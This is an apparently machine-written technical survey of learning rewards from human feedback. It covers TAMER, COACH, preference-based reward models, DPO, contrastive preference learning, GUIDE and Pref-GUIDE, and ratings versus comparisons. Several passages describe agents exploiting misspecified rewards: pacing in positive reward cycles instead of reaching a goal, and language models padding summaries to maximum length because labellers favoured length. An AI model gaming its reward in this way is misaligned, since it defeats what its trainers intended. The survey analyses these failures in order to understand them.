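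Christiano and colleagues found that longer clips were more useful per clip but less useful per frame. Human labellers needed a moment to understand any clip, however short, so cutting clips below 1 to 2 seconds saved little time. Above that length, the time to judge a clip grew roughly in proportion to its length. Christiano and colleagues therefore chose clips near the short end of this range, 1.5 seconds for the robots and 1.7 seconds for Atari. Longer Atari clips were also often easier to compare because they gave more context.

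Zhang and colleagues think the best clip length may vary with the person and the stage of training. They suggest letting labellers adjust it as they go.

The case for choosing queries by disagreement is weaker. Christiano and colleagues got better results on some tasks when they picked pairs at random instead, and they don't explain why. Perhaps the networks disagree most about odd clips that have little to do with the main task, so the program uses its queries on those. They also tested a single network in place of the ensemble, but measuring disagreement takes more than one network, so this version had to choose its queries at random too. The test therefore can't separate the benefit of averaging three networks from the effect of how the queries were chosen.

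### How this differs from TAMER

TAMER and preference learning both fit a model of a person's judgements. A TAMER trainer has to react within seconds, whereas a labeller comparing clips can take a break without affecting what the labels mean. Labellers still need to be available during the run, because the program keeps sending them clips of new behaviour to compare.

The labeller also sees very little of what the agent does. In the Atari experiments, 5,500 pairs of 25-step clips contain 275,000 steps, or about 0.5 per cent of the 50 million steps in a run. Leike and colleagues put the share at around 0.1 per cent for the method in general.

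The agent needs those 50 million steps because it can't act on r̂ directly, the way a TAMER agent acts on Ĥ. In the Atari version, r̂ doesn't even depend on the action, so the agent needs a full reinforcement learning run to learn which actions lead to high predicted rewards. At 15 steps per second, 50 million steps are about 930 hours of play, compared with Deep TAMER's 15 minutes on a different game.

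### The same loss in language models

*Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues, 2019) applied this approach to text, with a language model as the policy. In what has since become the standard method, described in *Reward Models Are Secretly Value Functions* (2026), a person or another language model compares two responses to the same prompt. The reward model is also a language model. It reads the prompt and a response and produces one score at the end. The loss is −log σ(r_w − r_l), where r_w and r_l are the scores of the preferred and rejected responses and σ(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ). This is the loss for clips, with one score for the whole response in place of a sum over steps. OpenAI's *Learning to summarize with human feedback* reports that a model with 1.3 billion parameters trained this way wrote better summaries than one with 12 billion trained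 only on examples. But the labellers tended to prefer longer summaries, and the models learned to write summaries of the maximum length.

Some laboratories now use *generative reward models*, which write out an assessment before giving a score. NVIDIA's *Nemotron 3 Nano* (2025) trains one by reinforcement learning on human preference data, rewarding it for matching people's ratings and ranking of two responses. According to the report, such models generalise better than Bradley–Terry models and are harder to exploit. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) drops the conventional scalar reward model. Instead, the language model itself grades responses using written criteria, which requires only a small set of human annotations. However, a model that judges well on a test isn't necessarily a good source of reward. In one experiment in *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (2026), the most accurate judge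 did not produce the best policy. Human comparisons also remain in use, and NVIDIA collected new preference data for the model it describes in *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* (2026).

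## Whether the learned function is a reward, a value or an advantage

All these methods turn human judgements into numbers, but they differ in what the numbers measure and how the agent should use them. An agent has to add up rewards over time, whereas an action value or an advantage already takes the future into account. An agent that adds up values or advantages as if they were rewards can learn behaviour its trainer did not want.

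The earlier methods that Li, Dibeklioğlu and colleagues (2020), in *Facial Feedback for Reinforcement Learning*, review read a trainer's score in roughly four ways:

| What the score is taken to be | What the agent does with it | Example |
|---|---|---|
| A reward | Maximises the discounted total | A controller for a simulated prosthetic arm |
| A verdict on one action, future included | Takes the action with the highest predicted score | TAMER |
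| An advantage | Makes the action more or less probable | COACH |
| Evidence about which behaviour the trainer wants | Infers the target policy | SABL and Policy Shaping |

*A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* sorts methods by where the signal enters. It separates additive shaping, which supplements the task's reward, from reward replacement and "reward-adjacent guidance". COACH seems closest to guidance, since it changes the policy without giving the agent a reward to maximise. But this classification doesn't determine what a score means. TAMER and preference-based reward models both replace the task's reward, yet only an agent trained on a preference model's r̂ looks beyond the next step.

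### Positive reward cycles

Suppose a dog is two steps from the door of a house. Its owner gives +1 for each step towards the door and −0.5 for each step away, and the session ends when the dog goes in. A dog that takes the scores as information about which steps are correct will walk straight in.

A dog that maximises its total reward may not walk through the door. With γ = 0.9, walking in is worth 1 + 0.9 = 1.9. Stepping forward and back forever is worth (1 − 0.45) / (1 − 0.81), or about 2.9, so the dog stays outside. With γ = 0.7, walking in is worth 1.7 and pacing only about 1.3. With γ = 1, the total from pacing grows without limit, so it exceeds any finite reward behind the door.

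This is a *positive reward cycle*, a sequence of actions that leads back to its starting point and earns more than zero in total. Knox and Stone (2014), in *Framing Reinforcement Learning from Human Reward*, call it a positive circuit and argue that it is common because people are generous with praise. They looked at 46 people who had trained TAMER agents on Tetris or Mountain Car. Forty-five gave more praise than criticism, and the other gave equal amounts. Even the eight Tetris trainers whose agents couldn't clear ten lines in a game gave more praise than criticism.

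To see how this affects an agent that looks ahead, Knox and Stone used each of 19 Mountain Car trainers' finished models as the reward function for a reinforcement learner. With γ = 1, all 19 models produced the worst possible result, in which the car never reached the top of the hill within the 400 steps allowed. With γ = 0.99, 18 of them produced the same result. The agents were still learning, because the total predicted human reward rose as performance fell. However, the trainers had scored agents with γ = 0, and might have scored a farsighted agent differently.

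A second experiment let the trainers adapt their feedback as they taught. Forty-two people each trained a simulated robot to find its way through a grid of 30 squares, and each robot's learning agent used one of five discount factors. Agents with higher discount factors reached the goal less often, and the difference between γ = 0 and γ = 1 was significant (p = 0.0006). Some trainers did adapt, and at γ = 0.99 and above, most gave more punishment than praise. One trainer, whose agent used γ = 0.9, reported that only the punishment key seemed to work.

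That was seldom enough. Knox and Stone checked the finished reward models for cycles and found at least one in 35 of the 42, including half of those from trainers who had mostly punished. (Their papers also give the share as 86.6 and 66.7 per cent, but neither figure matches this count.)

These results help explain why projects that learn from human scores have tended to discount future reward heavily. Programmers who write a reward function rarely set γ below 0.9, but earlier projects that learned from human scores used values such as 0.7 and 0.75, and TAMER uses 0. One project used 0.99, but its steps lasted only 5 milliseconds, so a reward one second away counted for about 13 per cent of its value.

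### Letting the agent continue after the goal

A low discount factor prevents the looping, but the trainer then has to teach every turn. Knox and Stone, in *Learning Non-Myopically from Human-Generated Reward*, tried removing the end of the task instead. When the agent reached the goal, it went back to the start and kept collecting reward, so it no longer lost future praise by arriving. Adding the same constant to every reward doesn't change the best policy in a task that never ends, so generous praise should do less harm.

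VI-TAMER learns Ĥ as TAMER does but treats it as a reward. It then calculates state values by *value iteration*, which repeatedly updates the value of every state from the values of its neighbours. This requires a model of where each action leads. In the grid, it updated all 30 squares about 40 times per step.

With this change, agents did about equally well at every discount factor below 1. Knox and Stone then tested whether the successful agents had learned more than a route. They started each agent from each of ten squares that were off the best path. Of the 19 successful agents with γ = 0.99, 18 reached the goal from all ten. When they blocked the best path, 9 of those 19 found another way, compared with one agent at γ = 0.9, one at γ = 1 and none at lower values. The farsighted agents seem to have learned where the goal was, though they may also have visited more of the test squares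 during training.

VI-TAMER works because the grid is small. In a larger task, a program can't keep updating every state and has to concentrate on those near the agent. When Knox and Stone tested an algorithm that did this, the median agent needed 250 steps to first reach the goal, compared with 70 for VI-TAMER. They suspect that praise was again the cause, because it raised the values of squares near the agent while distant squares kept their initial value of zero, so the agent had little reason to go further. Removing the end of the task therefore protects an agent that can calculate accurate values, but not necessarily one that is still learning them.

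### Praise as communication

People might create these cycles by accident and remove them if they understood the consequences. To find out, Ho, Cushman and colleagues compared two accounts of teaching in *People Teach With Rewards and Punishments as Communication, Not Reinforcements*. In the first, teachers design rewards for the learner to maximise. In the second, they use rewards to signal which actions are correct. Only teachers who expect the learner to maximise reward have a reason to avoid positive cycles.

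Participants saw a garden of nine tiles and had to teach dogs to follow a path to a house without stepping on the flowerbeds. They scored 24 moves, each by a different dog, on a scale from an electric shock to treats. They also said whether a dog would prefer certain mixtures of feedback, such as two scoldings and three praises, to nothing. Ho and colleagues used these answers, not just the numerical scale, to judge whether longer loops were worthwhile for the dog. Of the 39 participants, 36 created at least one positive loop.

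The wording of the scale made little difference. In a follow-up, 36 of 40 people created a cycle with a scale of physical rewards and punishments, and 35 of 40 did so with a scale of praise and scolding.

But Ho and colleagues found two large groups of similar size. One rewarded correct moves and punished incorrect ones, while the other rewarded any move onto the path, even in the wrong direction. The second group's scores would be a problem for TAMER as well as for a reward maximiser, because they make walking towards the house and walking away from it look equally good.

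In another experiment, people taught a dog whose moves the researchers had programmed to improve. After doing the task perfectly on two days, the dog walked a six-step loop through the path and garden. People scored each step from −1 to 1, and their total for the loop averaged +0.67. When the loop followed seven perfect days instead, the average total was +0.19, which was not significantly different from zero. Ho and colleagues still interpreted the scores as communication, since a teacher who wanted to discourage looping could easily have made the total negative.

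The same data bear on COACH's assumption that a score is an advantage. Praise for correct steps faded as the dog improved, which fits the assumption. But an action that the dog always takes has an advantage of zero, and people still clearly praised correct steps after a week of perfect behaviour. COACH also needs trainers to know how good the agent's current policy is, and they seem able to judge this. In the two-day version, participants' ratings of the dog's ability had an average correlation of 0.95 with its true ability. Their ratings of its improvement were much less accurate, with a correlation of 0.44.

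### One algorithm for three kinds of feedback

If trainers differ in what they mean by a score, a useful algorithm should cope with several meanings. *Convergence of a Human-in-the-Loop Policy-Gradient Algorithm With Eligibility Trace* considers three:

| Feedback | Score for action a in state s |
|---|---|
| Reward | The task's own reward for that step |
| Policy | 1 if the trainer would have taken action a, otherwise 0 |
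| Advantage | A(s,a) under the agent's current policy |

The algorithm it proposes, E-COACH (episodic COACH), differs from COACH in two ways. Its eligibility trace doesn't fade during an episode, which is equivalent to λ = 1, and each update shrinks with the number of steps t since the episode began:

e ← e + ∇ log π(a|s)

θ ← θ + α γᵗ f e

The trace returns to zero at the start of each episode.

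With reward feedback, the sum of these updates over an episode multiplies each action's direction by the discounted reward that came after it. On average, that reward is the action value Q(s,a), so E-COACH follows the ordinary policy gradient. With advantage feedback, the trace also credits an action with the scores of later actions, but these cancel out on average because the average advantage of the actions a policy takes is always zero. This leaves each action with its own advantage. In both cases, E-COACH approaches a local optimum or a saddle point, where the gradient is zero but the policy may not be the best one nearby.

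The proof for policy feedback treats the ones and zeros as rewards. A learner that always agrees with the trainer collects 1 + γ + γ² + …, the largest possible total, so the best policy is the one the trainer has in mind. The proof assumes that E-COACH gets close to a global optimum, which the proof for reward feedback does not establish.

The argument also depends on praise never stopping. If the session ends at the door, the dog from the earlier example collects 1 + 0.9 = 1.9 by going in, but 1 / (1 − 0.81), or about 5.3, by stepping forward and back, so the best policy under these scores is to stay outside. The argument holds if the task or the praise continues after the goal, as in Knox and Stone's version of the grid.

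### Where COACH ignores the discount factor

The paper argues that COACH can converge to the wrong policy because it doesn't use γ. Its example has five states in a row, with the agent starting in the middle. Going left earns 4 and then 10. Going right earns 10 and then nothing. The left route is worth 4 + 10γ and the right route 10, so the better choice changes at γ = 0.6:

| γ | Left | Right | Better choice |
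|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 9 | 10 | Right |
| 0.6 | 10 | 10 | Equal |
| 0.9 | 13 | 10 | Left |

According to the paper, COACH acts as if γ were 1, so the left route counts as 14 and COACH always takes it. That is true if the eligibility trace doesn't decay. But when λ is below 1, the first action gets less credit for the second reward, and the left route counts as 4 + 10λ. With λ set to 0.5, COACH would correctly go right when γ is 0.5.

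The paper acknowledges that λ can discount future rewards, but still objects that COACH gives updates late in an episode as much weight as early ones, while the policy-gradient objective gives them less. This difference matters when states share parameters, as in a neural network, because improving the policy in one state can then make it worse in another. If every state has its own parameters, the weighting only changes how fast each state's policy improves. The example therefore shows the risk of choosing λ carelessly more than it shows that COACH can't handle discounting.

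### Two tests with different results

The same paper tested E-COACH, TAMER and Q-learning on a 10-by-10 grid, running each algorithm ten times for 150 episodes. E-COACH and Q-learning learned well from all three kinds of feedback. TAMER did badly with reward feedback, as expected of an agent that looks only at the next score, and had difficulty with advantage feedback. The paper notes that TAMER did well with advantage feedback in other results, citing the conference version of MacGlashan and colleagues' COACH paper.

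Those results are mixed. MacGlashan and colleagues used an 8-by-5 grid where the direct route to the goal crosses bad squares that subtract a point each. They ran each combination 99 times and stopped an episode after 1,000 steps. Their "action" feedback resembles policy feedback, but adds a bonus for reaching the goal and a penalty for entering the bad squares.

| Test | Feedback | Q-learning | TAMER | COACH or E-COACH |
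|---|---|---|---|---|
| MacGlashan and colleagues | Reward | Learned | Could fail | Poor with λ = 0 |
| MacGlashan and colleagues | Action | Looped to avoid ending the episode | Best | Slightly behind TAMER |
| MacGlashan and colleagues | Advantage | Slow, and 14% of runs still failed after 100 episodes | Very bad at first, and 29% of runs never improved | Best |
| E-COACH paper | Reward | Learned | Poor | Learned |
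| E-COACH paper | Policy | Learned | Learned | Learned |
| E-COACH paper | Advantage | Learned | Had difficulty | Learned |

With advantage feedback, the median TAMER run suddenly caught up with COACH after about 10 episodes, which may be why the later paper counts this as a success. But nearly a third of the runs reached the time limit in all 100 episodes.

The two tests didn't even use the same TAMER. The E-COACH paper used the 2008 algorithm. MacGlashan and colleagues simplified the rule to

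Ĥ(s,a) ← Ĥ(s,a) + α f

which adds up the scores instead of predicting them. With α = 0.2, ten scores of +1 raise Ĥ to 2, whereas a regression would never go above 1. Neither test therefore shows how the usual real-time version of TAMER would respond to advantage feedback.

In theory, TAMER could learn from advantage feedback, because the best action always has the highest advantage. But advantages change whenever the policy does, so a TAMER agent would have to keep updating Ĥ. It only gets new scores for the actions it takes, so its predictions for the others can be out of date. In both tests, a program supplied the scores, and in the advantage condition it knew the agent's exact policy, which no human trainer would know.

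### What a preference between clips measures

The same question arises for comparisons. The Bradley–Terry formula that Christiano and colleagues used assumes that people prefer the clip with the higher total reward. Suppose a task gives a reward of −1 for every step until the agent reaches a door. One clip shows the agent taking two steps towards the door, and the other shows it taking two steps away. Both clips have a total of −2, so the formula predicts that people will choose at random, but most people would surely prefer the first.

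Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022), in *Models of Human Preference for Learning Reward Functions*, propose that people compare *regret*, which measures how far the behaviour in a clip falls short of the best possible. The regret of a clip is

regret = −Σ A*(s,a)

where A* is the advantage when the agent follows the best policy from then on. It is zero for the best action in a state and negative for any other. The probability that a person prefers clip 1 is then

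P₁ = 1 / (1 + exp(regret₁ − regret₂))

In the example, with γ = 1, a step towards the door has an advantage of 0. A step away has an advantage of −2, because the agent wastes that step and needs another to undo it. The clips have regrets of 0 and 4, so the model predicts a probability of 0.98 that people will choose the first clip.

Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues collected people's preferences in a grid-world delivery task and found that regret predicted those preferences better than total reward did. Regret is also consistent with the Enduro labellers' preference for clips in which the car was getting closer to overtaking.

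The regret assumption differs slightly from COACH's because regret compares an action with the best behaviour rather than with the agent's current behaviour. The correct judgement of an action therefore stays the same throughout training.

### Mistaking an advantage for a reward

The formula for choice by regret is the same as the formula for choice by total reward, with A* in place of r̂. If people choose by regret but the program models them as choosing by total reward, its reward network will therefore approximate A* instead of the reward. *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking It for Reward* (Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, 2023) works out the consequences.

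The mistake is often harmless. For an action with a certain result,

A*(s,a) = r + γV*(s′) − V*(s)

where V* is the state value under the best policy. The two added terms tell the agent at every step whether its prospects have improved, and an older theorem about reward shaping shows that adding terms of this kind doesn't change which policy is best. Reinforcement learning on A* therefore leads to the right behaviour, and often faster, because the agent no longer has to wait for distant rewards. This may help to explain why preference-based reward models work well even if people don't compare total rewards. But the reinforcement learning is unnecessary, since an agent that knows A* can simply take the action with the highest value, as a TAMER agent does with Ĥ.

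The danger comes from the additive constant, which comparisons can't determine. Suppose the program learns A* + 1.5 in the task with the door. A step forward is then worth +1.5 and a step back −0.5, so pacing back and forth earns +1 per round, which makes it a positive reward cycle.

Shifting the predictions to a mean of zero, as Christiano and colleagues did, doesn't prevent this. The optimal advantage function, A*, is never positive, so if the model has learned A*, the shift adds a positive constant to every prediction. The problem didn't arise in their experiments because their tasks had no early endings. Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues determine the constant by including clips that continue past the end of the task, where every step is worth zero.

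### Updating the policy straight from comparisons

If comparisons tell us about the best policy, a program may not need a separate reward model at all. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) showed how to leave it out for language models in *Direct Preference Optimization*. They start from the usual goal, which is to maximise the reward r(x,y) of a response y to a prompt x while staying close to a reference model π_ref. A number β sets the penalty for moving away from it. The best policy for this goal has a known form:

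π(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) exp(r(x,y)/β) / Z(x)

Z(x) is whatever makes the probabilities add up to 1. Calculating it would mean summing over every possible response, which is impractical. The key step is to solve the equation for the reward:

r(x,y) = β log( π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x) ) + β log Z(x)

The Bradley–Terry formula uses only the difference between two rewards. Both responses answer the same prompt, so the term with Z(x) is the same for each and cancels. What remains is a loss that contains only the policy and the reference model:

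loss = −log σ( β log( π(y_w|x) / π_ref(y_w|x) ) − β log( π(y_l|x) / π_ref(y_l|x) ) )

Here y_w is the preferred response, y_l is the rejected one, and σ is the logistic function from the language-model loss described earlier. Suppose β is 0.1 and training has tripled the probability of the preferred response and halved that of the rejected one. The difference in brackets is 0.1 × (log 3 + log 2) = 0.18, so the model assigns a probability of 0.54 to the person's choice. Minimizing the loss increases this difference further. The theory still includes a reward, which is now the policy's log-ratio to the reference model.

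This cancellation fails for clips of robots, which rarely start from the same state. *Contrastive Preference Learning* (Hejna, Rafailov and colleagues, 2023) solves this by using regret. If the agent's goal includes an entropy bonus with weight α, the best policy satisfies

A*(s,a) = α log π(a|s)

The probabilities in each state already add up to 1, so there is no Z to remove. Hejna and colleagues put this into the regret model, which gives

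P₁ = exp(S₁) / (exp(S₁) + exp(S₂)), where S = α Σ γᵗ log π(a|s) for each clip

Training then raises the probability of the actions in preferred clips relative to those in rejected ones. Suppose α and γ are both 1, and the policy steps towards the door with probability 0.8 and away from it with probability 0.2. It assigns 0.8² = 0.64 to the clip with two steps forward and 0.2² = 0.04 to the clip with two steps back. The predicted probability of preferring the first clip is 0.64 / (0.64 + 0.04), or about 0.94.

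The formula depends only on the ratio between the two clips' probabilities. Action probabilities of 0.4 and 0.1 would give the same 0.94, but the agent would then take actions that nobody has judged half the time. Hejna and colleagues reduce this risk by giving the rejected clip less weight.

Like COACH, contrastive preference learning changes the policy directly and treats human judgements as information about advantages. Unlike COACH's labels, its labels should stay valid as the policy improves. Hejna and colleagues tested it mainly on simulated robot arms, using preferences that a program generated from regret, so the labels matched the method's assumption. The method also requires knowing how heavily people discount the future when they compare clips, which is hard to determine.

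## Scores against comparisons as training data

A program can fit a reward model to scores, where a person gives each clip a number, or to comparisons, where a person picks the better of two clips. Christiano and colleagues collected comparisons, mainly because they found that people gave much more consistent comparisons than scores. Scores seem to contain more information, however. If one clip gets a 7 and another a 4, we know which one the person judged better, but we couldn't work out the two scores from that judgment alone.

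The choice between scores and comparisons raises two separate questions. The first is whether people judge more reliably by comparing than by scoring, and the second is whether a reward model learns better from comparisons even when every label is correct.

### Fitting a reward model to perfect scores

Christiano and colleagues tested the second question without people. A program supplied the true total reward of each clip, and they fitted r̂ to these totals by squared error instead of to comparisons. On the robot tasks, comparisons worked much better. In the Atari games, the two versions often performed quite differently, but neither was consistently better.

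They think the reason is that the scale of the rewards varies a lot in the robot tasks. Suppose the data contain two clips of a clumsy robot, with totals of 1 and 2, and one clip of a skilled robot, with a total of 60. Predicting 54 for the skilled robot adds 36 to the squared error. Predicting 1.5 for both clumsy clips adds only 0.5, even though it gives the better clip no higher score than the worse one. Training therefore mostly reduces errors on the large totals. A comparison label records only which clip was better, so r̂ can use a scale that is easier to learn.

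In the Atari games, Christiano and colleagues clipped the rewards, so the model effectively had to predict only whether a reward was positive or negative. This removed the problem of scale. They couldn't clip rewards in the robot tasks, where the relative sizes of the rewards matter for learning.

The scores in this test were exact, so it doesn't show how noise in human feedback would affect the results. The two versions may also have used different numbers of clips. If each score counts as one label, 700 scores cover 700 clips, while 700 comparisons cover up to 1,400.

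Ratings on a fixed scale avoid the problem of very large totals. *Reward Learning from Multiple Feedback Types* (Metz, Geiszl and colleagues, 2025) simulated six kinds of feedback in ten robot and driving tasks. A program rated each clip from 1 to 10 by dividing the range of clip totals into ten equal parts. The paper fitted the ratings by squared error and the comparisons with the Bradley–Terry formula, using data sets of 10,000 clips.

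Other kinds of feedback matched or beat comparisons across the tasks. Descriptions, which assign a value to a whole group of similar states and actions, usually gave the best results but are hard to collect from people. Demonstrations did best in a swimming task, which is a little surprising because *Multi-Modal, Multi-Environment Machine Teaching for Robust Reward Learning* (2026) proves that comparisons narrow down the possible reward functions more than demonstrations do. A comparison can rank clips that start from different situations, whereas a demonstration only shows what is best from its own starting point. But knowing more about the reward doesn't guarantee a better agent. Metz and colleagues found that a reward model's correlation with the true reward poorly predicted how well an agent trained on it would perform.

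Metz and colleagues also added noise to the true rewards and derived ratings and comparisons from these noisy rewards. The reward models for ratings and comparisons became noticeably less accurate, while the one for descriptions lost less accuracy. Because the ratings and comparisons had the same underlying errors, the experiment can't show whether people make fewer mistakes with one than with the other.

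### GUIDE: a model that replaces the trainer

In the GUIDE experiments, Zhang and colleagues added people's scores to the game's own reward. The trainer moves a mouse over a window beside the game, and its position gives a score between −1 and 1 at every step, so the scores are much finer than TAMER's. To allow for the trainer's delay, the program matches each score with what the agent was doing 2 seconds earlier in the bowling game and 1 second earlier in the two maze games. The agent's discount factor is high (γ = 0.99), so rewards well in the future still count.

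While the person scores, a second network learns by regression to predict the score from the state and the action. After 10 minutes the person leaves, and this network supplies the scores for another 10 minutes of training. It is the same kind of function as TAMER's Ĥ, but the agent treats its output as a reward and takes future rewards into account.

The 15 trainers who scored best on a set of cognitive tests had the most success. Their agents' success rates in the maze games were up to 30 percentage points higher than with ordinary reinforcement learning, and up to 50 points higher than with the Deep TAMER version. GUIDE also matched ordinary reinforcement learning in half the training time.

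GUIDE outperformed Deep TAMER, but it also used the game's reward and took future rewards into account, so its lead doesn't show that finer scores make better training data. Zhang and colleagues show that the network that replaces the trainer makes sensible-looking predictions on new stretches of play, but they don't compare it with other ways of continuing without the person. They also assume that a person's scores follow one fixed rule, H(s,a), throughout the session.

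### Evidence that one person's scores drift

*Pref-GUIDE* challenges that assumption using the recordings from the GUIDE experiment. Each score covers a very short stretch of play, consisting of three consecutive images and the agent's actions. The researchers used a pretrained image network to turn the images into lists of numbers, plotted them on a two-dimensional map where similar stretches lie close together, and coloured each point by its score. Neighbouring points would have similar colours if a trainer scored similar behaviour similarly. For most of the 50 trainers, neighbouring points had different colours, although the mismatch was less obvious in the bowling game.

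For one trainer, the researchers also picked eight stretches from each game and found each stretch's nearest neighbour at least 100 time steps away. Many pairs looked almost identical but had received very different scores.

The researchers suggest that trainers expect more as the agent improves. Someone might praise an agent for exploring a maze at first and criticise the same exploration later, when it should be heading for the treasure. The maps are consistent with this, but they don't show whether scores rose or fell over time, and random inconsistency would produce similar maps. The method may also cause some of the mismatch, because two similar sets of images can deserve different scores if the agent has just come from a different place, and a fixed delay will sometimes attach a score to the wrong moment.

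### Pref-GUIDE: comparing scores within five seconds

Pref-GUIDE leaves the session with the person unchanged but replaces the regression that follows it. The program takes a window of 10 consecutive scores, which covers about 5 seconds. It compares each score with every other, which gives 45 pairs. In each pair, the stretch of behaviour with the higher score wins, unless the scores differ by less than 5 per cent of the full range, in which case the pair counts as a tie. On a scale from −1 to 1 the margin is 0.1, so scores of 0.50 and 0.56 tie, and both beat 0.20. The program then moves the window forward by one score and repeats the process. Finally, it fits a reward model to all the pairs with the Bradley–Terry formula.

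Suppose a trainer gives exploring +0.6 and wandering +0.2 early in the session, then becomes stricter and gives them −0.2 and −0.6. If 80 per cent of the wandering happens early and 80 per cent of the exploring happens late, the average score is 0.04 for wandering and −0.04 for exploring, so a regression would learn that wandering is better. Within any 5-second window, however, exploring scores 0.4 higher than wandering, because the trainer's standard hardly changes in that time. The agent's policy hardly changes either, so comparing behaviours within a window also removes much of the effect of policy-dependent feedback.

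This is a fairly clean test of the two ways to use scores, because both methods started from the same saved agents and recordings and differed only in the reward model. The agents then trained without a person for 15 minutes in the bowling game and 50 minutes in each maze game.

With scores from the top 15 trainers, Pref-GUIDE did better than GUIDE's regression in all three games. With scores from all 50, it did slightly worse than regression in the treasure hunt. The researchers attribute this to trainers whose scores were too noisy or biased, since comparing scores carefully within a window can't help if most of them are wrong.

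They also tested the method with parts removed, using the top 15 trainers. The agents did worse when the program compared scores from anywhere in the session, and when it had no margin for ties. The first result supports the idea that a person's scores are more consistent over a few seconds than over a whole session. It also suggests that turning scores into comparisons isn't enough by itself. A useful further test would be to subtract each window's average from its scores and then run a regression. That would remove slow drift while keeping the size of the differences, and would show whether the comparisons themselves add anything.

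### Why 45 pairs are not 45 judgements

The paper presents the pairs as a way to get more training data from the same feedback, but all 45 results follow from 10 scores. If the trainer gets one score badly wrong, all 9 pairs that include it can be wrong. A person who made the 45 comparisons directly would make separate mistakes, which would partly cancel out.

The windows also overlap. At two scores per second, a 10-minute session produces about 1,200 scores, 1,191 windows and 53,600 pairs, of which only about 10,800 are distinct. The program counts a pair of neighbouring scores nine times, because nine windows contain both, but a pair nine places apart only once. One bad score can affect 90 entries in the data set.

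Reusing scores in this way may still help a neural network to learn, as a replay buffer does. But the number of pairs overstates how much information the trainer has given. The pairs also never compare behaviour from the first minute directly with behaviour from the ninth, so the model has to infer how they rank from similar behaviour that occurs in both parts of the session.

### Voting across trainers

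A second version, Pref-GUIDE Voting, combines the judgements of many people. Each trainer's reward model votes on every pair, with a tie counting as half a vote for each side, and the average becomes the label. If 30 of 50 models vote for the first stretch, 10 vote for the second and 10 produce a tie, the label is (30 + 5) / 50 = 0.7. The program then fits a final reward model to these labels.

Voting did better than GUIDE's regression and the single-trainer version of Pref-GUIDE in all three games. In the two maze games it also beat a reward that experts had designed by hand, which gave the agent credit for exploring and getting closer to its target. Replacing the averages with a simple majority verdict made the agents worse. Training a single model on everyone's comparisons worked better than voting in the bowling game but worse in the maze games.

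These results are stronger evidence about the value of having many trainers than about scores versus comparisons. GUIDE's regression used one person's scores, while Voting used 50 people's. The experiments didn't include an average of 50 regression models, which would have been the equivalent test.

Voting worked about equally well for the top 15 trainers and for all 50. The paper takes this as evidence that the vote filters out poor feedback. However, it describes the vote as using all 50 models, so the agents in the top-15 group apparently learned from all 50 trainers too, which would make similar results unsurprising. The top 15 make up 30 per cent of the trainers and cast between 29.9 and 31.0 per cent of the winning votes, so they sided with the consensus hardly more often than the others.

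### Whether people compare better than they score

Pref-GUIDE derives its comparisons from scores, but an older study suggests that asking for comparisons directly gives better ones. *When is it Better to Compare than to Score?* (Shah, Parekh and colleagues, 2014) used seven tasks on Amazon Mechanical Turk, with 100 people per task. Some people answered each question with a number, while others chose which of two items had the higher value. The researchers then turned the numbers into comparisons and counted the errors in both sets.

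| Task | Errors when people compared | Errors in comparisons derived from scores | Median time, comparing | Median time, scoring |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rating advertising taglines | 29% | 31% | 251 s | 342 s |
| Areas of circles | 6% | 18% | 98 s | 181 s |
| Counting spelling mistakes | 40% | 46% | 144 s | 525 s |
| Ages from photographs | 13% | 17% | 31 s | 70 s |
| Distances between cities | 17% | 46% | 84 s | 305 s |
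| Pitch of piano notes | 20% | 31% | 66 s | 134 s |
| Relevance of search results | 22% | 27% | 105 s | 185 s |

(The taglines and search results have no correct answer, so for those the table gives the rate at which people disagreed with one another.)

If people compared two items by silently scoring each one, the two error columns would be about the same. Shah and colleagues conclude that people compare in some other, more accurate way. This undermines the argument that scores must be at least as informative as comparisons because comparisons can be derived from them. That argument holds for a fixed set of answers, but people answer differently when asked to compare items than when asked to score them.

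A comparison contains less information than a score, so fewer errors per answer don't guarantee a better final estimate. Shah and colleagues estimated the true values from the raw answers of five people who gave scores or five who made comparisons, and repeated this 100 times. Comparisons gave a much smaller squared error for distances (0.168 against 0.330) and a somewhat smaller one for piano notes (0.444 against 0.508). For spelling mistakes, where both kinds of answer were about equally noisy, scores gave a very slightly smaller error (0.350 against 0.358).

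Their theory explains why collecting more data doesn't change which format is more accurate. With n scores spread evenly over d items, the average squared error per item is dσ²/n, where σ is the noise in one score. With comparisons, the error shrinks at the same rate, but with a different noise level and constant. *Estimation from Pairwise Comparisons* (2015) likewise finds that the better format depends on the two noise levels and the range of the true values, not on the number of items or answers. Shah and colleagues therefore recommend trying both formats on a few items with known answers.

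*Provable Benefits of Policy Learning from Human Preferences in Contextual Bandit Problems* (2023) reaches a similar conclusion for choosing actions. In its theory, preferences are better than ratings when they contain less human bias and uncertainty, but have no provable advantage when both are equally affected.

There is some evidence that people give detailed scores less consistently than good-or-bad labels. In *From “Thumbs Up” to “10 out of 10”*, Yu, Aronson and colleagues (2023) asked one group of crowdworkers to judge a robot's behaviour as good or bad and another to score it on a numerical scale. They found that the group using the scale labelled the same data less consistently, but that scores on a scale still helped the robot learn when the algorithm handled them properly.

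### Ratings and comparisons of the same kind of clip

White, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Rating-Based Reinforcement Learning*, ran the most direct test of scores against comparisons with human labels on agents. Twenty people each spent 30 minutes rating clips and 30 minutes comparing them, in random order. Seven worked on a simulated robot called Cheetah, seven on another called Swimmer and six on a third called Hopper, which had to learn a backflip. The ratings had only two levels, good and bad.

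White and colleagues did not fit these ratings by squared error. Their program adds up the predicted rewards in a clip and rescales the total to a number R between 0 and 1. It places a boundary b so that the model calls as many clips good as the person did. With two levels, their formula simplifies to

P(good) = 1 / (1 + exp(−k(R − b)))

where k reflects how consistent the ratings are. If R is 0.8, b is 0.6 and k is 10, the probability is 0.88. This is the Bradley–Terry formula with a fixed standard in place of the second clip, so the method avoids the problem of scale that hurt regression in Christiano and colleagues' test.

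Agents learned about as well from ratings as from comparisons in Cheetah, and as well or better from ratings in Swimmer. Both methods produced backflips, and the researchers thought the one learned from ratings looked better. When one of the researchers supplied the labels, ratings did better in both Cheetah and Swimmer, but with only one run each.

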